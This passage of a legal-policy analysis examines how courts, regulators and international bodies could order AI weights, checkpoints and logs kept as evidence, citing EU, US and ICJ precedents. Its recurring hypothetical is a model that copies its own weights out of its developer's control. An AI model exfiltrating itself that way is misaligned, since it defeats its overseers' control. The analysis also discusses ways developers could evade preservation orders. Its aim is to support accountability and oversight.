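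*Grupo Mexicano* has exceptions, for example where the claimant asserts a right to the particular property in dispute, and state laws sometimes let creditors seize assets before judgment. The decision also doesn't affect orders to preserve evidence, such as the one against OpenAI. But many leading AI developers are American, so an adjudicator who relied on freezing orders would find them mostly unavailable in the country where they would be needed most.

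### Why money is a poor model for weights

A freezing order keeps money available for whoever wins. A breach finding against a developer might lead to a fine, and a freeze could help ensure that the developer pays it. The freeze would do little to help the panel decide whether the developer was in breach.

The usual terms of a freezing order could even let the evidence disappear. English freezing orders normally have a maximum sum, and a defendant that keeps assets worth more than that can move the rest. A developer with billions of dollars could leave enough cash in London and send its weights wherever it liked. The usual terms also allow ordinary business, which for an AI company includes deleting old logs and retraining models. A judge could remove both terms, but the order would then be, in effect, a preservation order.

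The hardest problem is that weights can be copied. When a defendant moves a million pounds out of an account, the balance falls and the bank has a record of where the money went. If a developer copies its weights to a server abroad, nothing appears to be missing. The panel might find the transfer in network records, but only if someone had kept them. If the developer had published the weights, punishing it would not bring them back.

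A ban on transfer is more promising against a formal sale than against an engineer who secretly copies the files. Buying a frontier model involves lawyers, contracts and technical checks, so a buyer is likely to learn of the ban and worry about being held in contempt.

### Could cloud companies play the part of banks?

Many AI developers rent storage and processors from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Like a bank, a cloud company holds something valuable for a customer, follows the customer's instructions and can refuse them. Under the English model order, anyone who has notice of the order and knowingly helps the defendant break it is in contempt. If the panel's order had the same force, serving it on the cloud company as well as the developer would remove an easy way for the developer to evade it.

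The technology to freeze stored files partly exists. Amazon's storage service has a "legal hold" setting that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a protected version of a file until someone lifts the hold. By default, the customer, in this case the AI developer, decides who can lift it. To enforce a freeze, the host would have to take that permission away from the developer or copy the files to an account the developer does not control.

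Unlike a bank, which knows how much money is in an account, a host may not know which of a customer's files are model weights. If the developer encrypts them with its own key, the host can't find out. The order would have to identify the accounts and storage locations and require the developer to preserve the key, because an encrypted copy is unusable without it. A host that froze the whole account to be safe would shut down the developer's service and perhaps other companies' products.

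Some developers own their data centres, so there is no independent host to notify. Others rent from companies that have invested heavily in them, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. Those hosts are poor choices as neutral custodians, although they would have a lot to lose by defying a court. The Barclays ruling also suggests that, if the law treated hosts like banks, a host that carelessly failed to preserve the evidence might owe the complainant nothing.

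### The sale of Character.AI

AI records can also be sold when their owner runs out of money. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Giella (2026) notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had faced allegations that its chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm. The chats for sale were therefore also possible evidence.

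In November the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of Character.AI users' data. By their account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data also included risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. The attorneys general also said the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. The only bidder disclosed at that stage was formed one day before the company selected it, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

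Bot Mutiny reported that the auction was due on 1 December. Selling the platform without the chats of users under 18 would be one way to answer the objection. This would protect children's privacy, but it could put evidence at risk. If someone sued over what a chatbot had told a 15-year-old, the relevant chats would be with a bankrupt company that had little money to store them and good reason to delete them. The duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit might prevent the deletion, but someone would have to pay for the storage and keep the files secure. A sealed copy would keep the chats from the buyer while preserving them as evidence.

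A judge may also be unwilling to ban the sale outright, because creditors need the bankrupt company's assets sold and the dispute could take years. A more realistic order would let the sale go ahead once an independent expert has copied the evidence, on condition that the buyer takes over the duty to preserve it. A buyer that is only a few weeks old has no record of compliance, so the independent copy matters more than the buyer's promise.

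### What the orders would do in the invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case has its offices in London, rents its data centre in another country and faces the complaint about a model that copies itself.

A search order would mainly help secure items in the offices, such as laptops, notebooks, external drives and perhaps a printed memo about the training plan. It might reveal that a team had kept its own checkpoints. But the statute behind search orders covers only premises in England and Wales, so the search party could not enter the data centre. The order would also be hard to justify unless someone inside the company had warned that colleagues were deleting files.

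An imaging order would reach further, because it requires the defendant to give access to its online accounts, wherever the servers are. The expert could copy the deployed weights, the saved checkpoints, the code and the last 30 days of logs. The expert could not recover the March logs if they had already expired, or copy logs that did not yet exist. The successor model would keep changing after the copy, so the expert would have to return or the developer would have to keep saving checkpoints. The panel would still need the authenticity checks described earlier, because the expert could accurately copy the wrong files.

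A freezing order that named the weights and omitted the maximum sum would forbid the developer to sell or publish the model during the year before the decision, but it would not require anyone to copy the weights. If the developer retrained the model to remove the behaviour, it could argue, probably correctly, that it had improved the asset. The panel would therefore need the imaging order first, and could add the freezing order if it had evidence of a planned sale or a move abroad.

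Two legal obstacles would remain in England. The statute on search orders applies only to evidence for proceedings in the English courts. The wider rules allow interim remedies in support of proceedings elsewhere, but a treaty panel's proceedings might not qualify unless Parliament legislated to include them.

The other obstacle is the privilege against self-incrimination, which could matter if crossing the red line were also a crime. In *Rank Film v Video Information Centre*, a 1981 case about pirated films, the House of Lords held that defendants had to let a search party look for and remove illegal copies, but could refuse to answer questions or hand over documents that might lead to their prosecution. Parliament then removed the privilege in intellectual property cases, though not in disputes generally. An engineer might therefore be entitled to refuse to say where the old checkpoints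 are, even if the developer had to let an expert look for them.

The undertaking in damages could discourage a complainant from applying. A sealed copy of the weights costs the developer little, so the complainant would risk little by asking for one. But a ban on transfer that stopped the sale of an AI company could cause losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, which no charity and few small states would risk owing. English law relaxes the undertaking for some environmental claims, where a judge must take care not to make the case prohibitively expensive, and a red-line treaty could include a similar rule. English courts also do not normally require the undertaking from a public authority that is enforcing the law, so a regulator could ask for the same ban at much lower risk.

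## What can regulators already order AI companies to keep?

A claimant who wants a search, imaging or freezing order has to persuade a judge first, but some regulators can order a company to keep evidence without going to court. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of 2026.

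### The Grok order

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt, and some used it to make children appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of Grok-generated child sexual abuse images that users spread on X at 23,000 or more.

The Commission announced the order on 8 January. According to GDN Online, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was telling X to keep its documents "because we have doubts about your compliance" and might ask for them later. He added that it had not opened a new formal investigation. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) described the order as preventive.

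The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which places its heaviest duties on very large platforms such as X. News reports don't name the article, but the obvious basis is Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. It lets the Commission oblige a very large platform to retain "all documents deemed to be necessary" to assess whether the platform complies with the Act. Unlike a claimant seeking a search order in England, the Commission need not show a strong case or a risk that the company will destroy anything.

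*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) lets the European Commission decide which documents a company must keep and for how long, and extend that period if necessary. A company that disobeys, intentionally or negligently, risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Prighter.

The Grok order extended an earlier one. In January 2025 the Commission told X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms, which choose the posts each user sees. That order ran from 17 January to 31 December 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Elon Musk's X told to provide more information to EU investigation*, and would have ended sooner if the Commission had finished its investigation. The panel in the invented case would need similar forward-looking wording to cover the successor model.

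The 2025 order expired on 31 December, and the Commission announced the extension eight days later, when the scandal was already under way. Unless the Commission had adopted the extension earlier, X was under no retention order for about a week.

On 26 January, 18 days after the order to keep the evidence, the Commission opened a formal investigation. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

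Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026, four weeks before the order was due to expire. The Commission had apparently not announced an extension by then, and no court challenge seems to have become public. If the order lapses while the investigation continues, X could resume deleting Grok records on its normal schedule unless another duty requires it to keep them.

### Whether "documents and data" includes weights

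The Commission has not published the text of the order. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that it covers all data related to Grok, and weights are data in the ordinary sense of the word. Including them also makes practical sense, because the Commission needs to test the version that made the images to fully judge whether X assessed Grok's risks properly.

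X could answer that the Commission may not order more than Article 72 allows. The article lets the Commission demand access to "databases and algorithms", but its wording on retention covers only "documents", and X could argue that the drafters left algorithms out on purpose. Under the 2023 implementing regulation, "database" includes any relevant data assets the company has, but that definition appears in a passage about access. X would have the stronger argument on the article's wording, though the Commission would have the stronger one on its purpose, and apparently no court has decided the question.

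Another difficulty is that the order binds X, while its sister company xAI develops Grok. Vergnolle finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that X should have covered it in its risk reports, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This argument would help the Commission reach the Grok that X's users see, but would help less with xAI's training checkpoints, which X may never have held. A platform that rented its chatbot from an unrelated developer could truthfully say that it had no weights to keep.

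The Commission could have avoided most of this by specifying that it wanted the deployed weights, the system prompts, the image filters, and the date of every change to them.

### Duties, orders and inspections

The DSA order is one of three kinds of power that people often confuse:

- A record-keeping duty applies all the time to every company that the law covers, before anyone suspects anything.
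- A retention order tells one company to keep particular material because a regulator has a question about it. It is a regulator's version of a preservation order.
- An inspection power lets officials see, test or copy whatever exists when they ask.

A regulator with only an inspection power can't recover logs that the company has already lawfully deleted. A record-keeping duty requires the company to keep the logs but doesn't give anyone the right to read them. The EU's AI Act now contains all three, but they apply to different companies and files.

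### What the AI Act makes companies record

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties concern high-risk systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

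So nine years after the launch, an investigator could still read the developer's description of the system but might not have the system to check it against. The duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots, have the same weakness. Article 53 requires their developers to maintain documentation of the training process, the data and the computing power used, but does not require them to keep the model.

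The duties for high-risk systems, including the six-month minimum for keeping logs, are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

### Article 73(6) and the duty not to disturb the scene

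Article 73 of the AI Act comes closest to treating a model as evidence. When a high-risk system is involved in a serious incident, the provider must report it, normally within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if someone has died and two days in the most widespread cases. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Paragraph 6, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

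This addresses the danger that a well-meant repair destroys the evidence. But the paragraph only requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to get their agreement or save a copy of the weights first. A provider could email the authorities and overwrite the weights the same day.

The ban's timing is also loosely defined. It applies during the investigation that follows the report, so a provider could argue that it was free to alter the system in the days before reporting. It could also argue that a routine update is not an "investigation". Both arguments would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a regulator would have good answers to them, but the old weights might be gone by then.

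Lawyers could disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. It may have applied since August 2026, because the postponed dates concern the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a separate chapter on what happens after a system reaches the market. This would make little practical difference, because the article covers only providers of high-risk systems, and probably no system will count as high-risk until the postponed rules begin.

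The model in the invented case would probably fall outside Article 73 even then, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. A general-purpose agent does not become high-risk by copying itself onto other machines.

### The AI Office's new power

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that it gave the Commission narrower powers than the DSA did. The Commission could not directly interview people or carry out inspections unless it took over the role of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The 2026 amendments gave that role, for some systems, to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

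They also added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office require a company to retain "all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The word "data" leaves less doubt than there is under the DSA about whether weights are covered. The article does not mention weights, but a developer would find it hard to argue that they are neither data nor documents.

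According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the power covers systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines, such as Grok on X. Exceptions include some systems used by police, border authorities and banks.

The AI Office could therefore issue a second Grok order with broader wording than the first, though there is no sign that it has. It could use the order to check compliance with the EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photographs, which took effect at the start of December 2026.

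Article 75a also gives officials an inspection power that resembles the English imaging order. They may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its data on any medium and take copies "in any form". They may seal records, but only for as long as the inspection requires. A national court may have to authorise the visit first, and the police can help if the company resists. Officials can't enter a data centre outside the EU, such as one in Texas, but the article also provides for remote inspections.

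Two limits matter for the invented case. Article 75a covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and its retention power does not clearly extend to a model that the developer only sells to other companies through an API. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that trained a self-copying model and never released it could argue that the AI Office had no authority to request its checkpoints.

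A developer might also argue that the AI Office has to open an investigation before it can use the retention power. The AI Office may use its ordinary market surveillance powers before it opens one, but the article lists the retention power separately, as an addition to those powers. The AI Office must notify the company when it opens an investigation.

### When deleting the evidence is cheaper

A company that ignores an Article 75a order can be fined under *Article 75c* (Future of Life Institute), which refers to the AI Act's middle tier of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an inspection or answer questions, but retention orders are not on the list of things it can enforce this way. That is a pity, because a daily penalty could make a company switch off its deletion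 schedule, though it can't restore files already deleted.

The fines for destroying evidence are lower than those for the most serious breaches the evidence might prove. The table shows the maximum fines for a company with annual turnover of €50 billion.

| Law | Ignoring a retention order | Most serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 1%, or €500 million | 6%, or €3 billion |
| AI Act | 3%, or €1.5 billion | 7%, or €3.5 billion |

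If a company were sure that one checkpoint, and nothing else, would prove the case against it, deleting that checkpoint could save it €2 billion or more. Companies are rarely that sure, because copies turn up and employees talk, and a regulator that catches the deletion will look harder at everything else. But a red-line treaty with the same scale of penalties would still give a guilty developer a reason to disobey a preservation order. The penalty for destroying evidence should be at least as high as the penalty for the breach, or the panel should be free to draw an adverse inference.

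### What the Commission can see under Regulation 2026/1755

Under separate rules for general-purpose models, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about the models, evaluate them, order corrective measures and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

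The access it allows is remarkably deep. The Commission may ask for:

- the model's API;
- internal access, which can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and state the technical means and a deadline in its decision. It can also specify a minimum speed, which matters for tests that need hundreds of runs. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

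The regulation contains no duty to retain records or to keep a version of the model available. The provider must give access to every element of the model "concerned" that the evaluation needs, but the regulation has no rule for when that version no longer exists. For example, the Commission might ask in May for the model that was in service in March. If the provider has since retrained it and overwritten the old weights, it can truthfully say so and offer the May version, and a complete inspection of that version might reveal nothing.

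Once the Commission has issued its decision, the provider has a legal duty to give access, so deletion becomes much harder to defend. A quick decision could work as an improvised retention order if it named the exact version and required the provider to submit a hash of the weights immediately. It would be a second-best tool because the regulation refers to access to the weights, and a provider could argue that this does not entitle the Commission to take a copy. If experts test the model on the provider's machines and don't keep a copy, nobody can repeat their tests after the provider retires it.

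The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This stops the provider from learning the test questions and training the model to pass them. But the provider then has no record of what the experts did, and could later claim that they altered the model or misreported its answers, so the Commission would need to keep a full record of its own.

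Another article lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one that looks sound at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The wording also seems broad enough to cover an order to keep a sealed copy, which would be far milder. But the urgency has to come from the danger of the model, and the risk of losing evidence does not obviously count. A ban without a copy could make that loss more likely, because a developer that can't sell a model has less reason to keep it.

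The mismatch is clearest in the time limits. The Commission has five years to fine a provider. Steps such as requesting documents or access restart this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. So the Commission could lawfully bring a case in 2034 about something a model did in 2027, even though the provider had no duty to keep that model after retiring it.

### California, New York and the EU code of practice

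American law on the largest AI models is more recent and requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not expressly require them to keep the logs or the model behind such a report.

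New York's RAISE Act was stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and the duty to keep test records appears to have been dropped. Even the original bill did not require developers to keep the version of the model they had tested, which outsiders would need in order to repeat the tests.

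The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has the longest retention periods of the three. It is also the only one that closely fits the invented case, because its list of serious incidents includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. A signatory would have to send a first report within five days and keep the information it gathered about the incident for at least five years. That would probably cover the logs its investigators had examined, but it might not cover logs they hadn't examined.

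| Rule | What the developer must keep | Period | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unredacted versions of its published safety documents | 5 years | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Unredacted safety protocol and repeatable records of tests | Deployment plus 5 years | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Apparently much the same as SB 53 | Apparently 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
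| Code of practice, documentation | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | 10 years after release | None under the code; AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover may apply |
| Code of practice, serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | At least 5 years | The same |

The state penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour. The state laws matter more as grounds for a lawsuit, because an attorney general who sues can ask a court for the kind of order OpenAI received in New York.

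### The missing checkpoints

Intermediate checkpoints are the files most likely to show when a behaviour first appeared. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep them, and each law omits them in a different way.

| Rule | Kind of power | How a checkpoint could still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 72 | Retention order | The article mentions only "documents", and a platform may not hold its supplier's checkpoints. |
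| AI Act, Articles 12, 18 and 19 | Record-keeping duty | The logs start when the system is in use, and the documents only describe the training. |
| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Limit on altering the system | It protects the system involved in the incident, not earlier versions of it. |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Retention order and inspection | An order could name checkpoints, but would come after the software had deleted most of them. |
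| Regulation 2026/1755 | Inspection | The Commission can see only what the provider still has. |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Record-keeping duty | They cover safety documents and, in the original New York bill, test records. |
| Code of practice | Record-keeping duty | A developer can document its evaluations fully and delete every model it evaluated except the last. |

Article 75a is the most useful of these for a regulator who already suspects something, because the AI Office decides what is necessary and could list checkpoints by date. It could help most with a model still in training, because the order would take effect before the later checkpoints existed. For a finished model, only a record-keeping duty that applied before anyone complained would have helped.

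By the earlier estimate, storing a selection of the invented model's checkpoints would be cheap enough for such a duty. A lawmaker who thought even that was too burdensome could require companies to keep only a hash of each checkpoint and the date of any deletion. Companies could still delete the files, but a regulator would know how many had existed and when each was deleted.

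## Could an international body order a state to keep such evidence?

A regulator can order a company to keep records only if it has jurisdiction over the company, and it has little power over a foreign government. If the developer in the invented case worked for its own government, or if that government declined to help, the complaint would become a dispute between states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears such disputes, has ordered states to preserve evidence in at least three cases since 2020. In November 2026 it ruled that Myanmar had disobeyed one of these orders.

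### The tests for provisional measures

The ICJ often takes years to decide a case, so Article 41 of its Statute lets it order provisional measures in the meantime. The ICJ's *Armenia v. Azerbaijan* (2021) sets out the usual tests:

1. The treaty or declaration that the complaining state relies on appears, at first sight, to give the Court jurisdiction.
2. The rights that the state claims are at least plausible.
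3. The measures it requests are linked to those rights.
4. Without the measures, the rights could suffer irreparable harm.
5. The matter is urgent, meaning there is a real and imminent risk of that harm before the final decision.

The complaining state doesn't have to prove a breach at this stage, and both sides can still argue every point after the order. The Court treats a case as urgent when the harmful act could "occur at any moment", and a developer's nightly deletion of logs would easily meet that test.

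The link could be harder to show because provisional measures protect rights, and a checkpoint is only evidence of a breach. The complaining state would have to argue that its right to have the treaty obeyed is worth little if nobody can prove a violation. This argument would probably succeed, since the Court has accepted requests to preserve evidence under other treaties. A red-line treaty could still remove the doubt by giving each member an express right to have relevant records kept.

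For decades lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey provisional measures. The ICJ settled the question in *LaGrand* (2001), holding that its provisional measures are legally binding. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death without telling them that they could contact their consulate. Germany went to the Court on 2 March 1999, the day before the second brother's execution. The next day, without holding a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. The case also shows that the Court can issue an order overnight, though it rarely does.

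### The sealed documents of Timor-Leste

The closest precedent for a sealed copy is *Timor-Leste v. Australia*. In December 2013, Australian intelligence agents seized papers and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste was then in arbitration with Australia over a $40 billion oil and gas treaty and alleged that Australia had spied on it during the treaty negotiations, according to HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014).

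Timor-Leste asked the ICJ to have all the material sealed and delivered to The Hague. It also asked for a list of everyone who had seen the material and for any copies to be destroyed. Australia's attorney-general answered with a written promise that nobody working on the arbitration or on maritime negotiations would see the contents, but kept an exception for national security. The Court presumed that Australia would honour the promise, but still thought the exception left a risk, because information shown to security officials could reach other people.

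In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the ICJ ordered Australia, by twelve votes to four, to keep the documents, the data "and any copies thereof" under seal until the Court decided otherwise. Judge Greenwood thought that a state's formal promise to the Court is binding, so no real risk remained, and he worried that the order ignored Australia's right to protect its officials. Judge Cançado Trindade thought the order was too weak, because a court should not base its decisions on a party's promises and the material should have gone to the Court's own building.

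The material stayed sealed until Australia decided to return it, and Australia still needed the ICJ's permission to do so. In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2015), the ICJ authorised the return only if the material was still sealed and a representative of Timor-Leste supervised. Australia returned it on 12 May 2015, according to *Cases before International Courts and Tribunals* (2017), and Timor-Leste then dropped the case.

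Much of this would transfer to AI evidence. The order covered electronic data and copies, it did not depend on who was right, and nobody could open or move the material without a further decision. But the Court was protecting a secret, and nobody feared that Australia would destroy the papers, so it could leave them with the state whose conduct was in dispute. A government accused of helping to build a forbidden model might want the weights destroyed. If the panel left a sealed copy with that government, a hash lodged on the first day would show whether the copy had been replaced, but the panel could not use it to recover a deleted file.

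The case also took 76 days from application to order. However, the day after Timor-Leste applied, the Court's president wrote to Australia asking it to do nothing that might prejudice the rights in dispute. Australia's attorney-general then told the intelligence agency to keep the material sealed until the end of the hearings. The letter was not binding, but it helped protect the material during the risky first weeks. The chair of a red-line panel should have the power to impose the same restraint by binding order.

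### Orders to preserve evidence

The Court protected documents in Timor-Leste's case because they were confidential, but in four later cases states asked it to protect material as evidence.

| Case | Days from application to order | Decision on evidence | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia v. Myanmar (2020) | 73 | Ordered unanimously | The ICJ found in 2026 that Myanmar had breached the order |
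| Armenia v. Azerbaijan (2021) | 82 | Refused | Two years later the ICJ ordered Azerbaijan to preserve certain records |
| Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria (2023) | 161 | Ordered by 13 votes to 2 | People burned or looted some records when the government fell; apparently no ruling on compliance |
| South Africa v. Israel (2024) | 28 | Ordered by 15 votes to 2 | Apparently no ruling on compliance |

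The three successful requests led to almost the same wording. The text reprinted in Rohingya Vision's *UN court indicates provisional measures* required Myanmar to take "effective measures" to keep evidence of the alleged genocide and stop anyone from destroying it. This wording is very broad and leaves the accused state to decide what counts as evidence and which measures are effective. Under a similar order for AI, a government could say in good faith that it had preserved the final weights and technical reports, and that nobody had told it to keep intermediate checkpoints.

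The delays matter as much as the wording. Under a 30-day deletion schedule, a wait of 28 days would leave about two days' worth of the logs that existed when the complaint arrived, and the other waits would leave none. Records of torture in a government archive may survive waits that long. Syria's case was slow partly because the Court postponed the hearing at Syria's request, and Syria then did not attend.

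In South Africa's case, the judges at first left out a requested measure requiring Israel to let fact-finding missions into Gaza. In May 2024 they ordered Israel to admit UN investigators looking into allegations of genocide. Such access matters because a duty to preserve evidence is hard to check if no outsider can see what evidence exists. An AI panel would have the same difficulty with a data centre, although it could demand a list of files and hashes without sending anyone.

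### Why the Court refused Armenia

Armenia accused Azerbaijan of racial discrimination during and after their war in 2020, and asked the Court to make Azerbaijan preserve the evidence. Azerbaijan made a similar request against Armenia. On 7 December 2021 the judges refused both in the same words, finding that such measures were "not warranted" in the particular circumstances. They gave no other reason, either in Armenia's case or in the ICJ's *Application of the CERD* (2021), the parallel order on Azerbaijan's request. (CERD is the UN convention against racial discrimination.)

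A comparison with Myanmar suggests why the Court did not at first order Azerbaijan to preserve evidence. An expert quoted in *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* said that an order to preserve evidence was "not a typical provisional measure", and pointed to persuasive evidence from The Gambia that someone had already destroyed material. Much of that evidence probably came from a UN fact-finding mission. Armenia had shown damage to churches and gravestones, but that damage was itself the alleged violation, and the Court may have wanted a clearer sign that Azerbaijan would destroy proof. When the Court returned to the case in November 2023, after most ethnic Armenians had fled Nagorno-Karabakh, it ordered Azerbaijan to preserve their identity, registration and property records, a specific set of files that there was obvious reason to think were at risk.

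A request in an AI case should name the files and attach the deletion schedule, which shows when the evidence would be deleted. Few applicants in The Hague have been able to give a date for the loss of their evidence.

Despite the refusals, the Court ordered both countries to avoid anything that might aggravate the dispute or make it "more difficult to resolve". Destroying the main evidence would arguably do that, but the wording is too general to rely on to stop a program that deletes old checkpoints.

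### Myanmar's breach

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. The court also found that Myanmar had violated its 2020 order to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ*, a page about the case by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). Myanmar's government called the judgment unfair and a "great disappointment" (*Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)).

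The finding came almost seven years after the order. Myanmar had to report on its compliance every six months, so about 13 reports fell due in that time. These became public only shortly before February 2026, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Until then, few outsiders could compare what Myanmar told the judges with what was happening in the country. The remedies that the IIMM lists, such as prosecutions, compensation and the safe return of refugees, concern the genocide and not the lost evidence. In 2020, a state might have concluded that disobeying the order would have fairly mild consequences.

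The Gambia won anyway, largely because others had been collecting evidence that Myanmar could not reach. The UN's Human Rights Council created the IIMM in September 2018, more than a year before The Gambia sued, to gather and preserve evidence of serious crimes. The IIMM gave both sides 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports. The judges gave considerable weight to the statements and to six of the reports because the IIMM had produced them carefully.

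This is the least reassuring part of the precedent for AI. Refugees in Bangladesh can describe a massacre, but few people outside a developer could describe its reward signals, and nobody can reconstruct a deleted checkpoint from memory. Customers' logs, cloud companies' records and former employees' testimony could fill some of the gap, and an AI panel should start collecting them at once. But if the developer and its government destroyed both the weights and the training records, the complaining state would be in a much weaker position than The Gambia was.

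### Arbitrators

States could send red-line disputes to arbitrators instead of the ICJ. The best-known template for interim orders in arbitration is Article 17 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a text the UN's trade law commission revised in 2006 for countries to copy into their own legislation. Article 17 lets arbitrators order a party to preserve evidence that may be relevant and material to the dispute.

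The conditions for an order to preserve evidence are lighter than for other interim measures. Normally the applicant must show that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't properly repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to the other side, and that it has a reasonable chance of winning. When the order is to preserve evidence, the arbitrators apply these conditions only as far as they think appropriate. This is sensible because an order to keep a file usually costs far less than an order to stop trading.

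The Model Law also has a version of the surprise order, called a preliminary order. Arbitrators can issue it before hearing the other side if advance notice might defeat the purpose of a measure. It binds the parties for 20 days, but courts cannot enforce it. The arbitrators must hear the other side before turning it into a normal interim measure, which courts can enforce, including in other countries that have adopted these provisions. In the invented case, a preliminary order issued on the first day would stop the logs from expiring while the developer prepared its objections.

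Arbitrators have power only over parties that agreed to arbitration, and the Model Law was written for commercial disputes, so a treaty panel could not simply invoke it against a developer that had not consented. Governments could obtain that consent by making it a condition of a licence to train large models. The developer would then be a party to the arbitration, and the panel would not need to act through the state.

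### Asking another country to preserve data

Police face the same deletion schedules as an AI panel would, and states have created a fast procedure for preserving data before it is deleted. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, has about 80 members, including the United States but not China. Article 16 requires each member to be able to order the rapid preservation of specified computer data, especially data that may soon be lost or changed. The holder must keep the data for as long as necessary, up to 90 days at a time, and the authorities can require the holder to keep the order secret.

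Article 29 extends this across borders by letting one member ask another to preserve data on its territory before sending the slower formal request for the data. The country that receives the request must preserve the data for at least 60 days and, once the formal request arrives, until it has decided on that request. Members also maintain contact points available day and night. The treaty separates preservation from disclosure, much as English imaging orders do, so a country can agree to keep a file without agreeing to let anyone see it.

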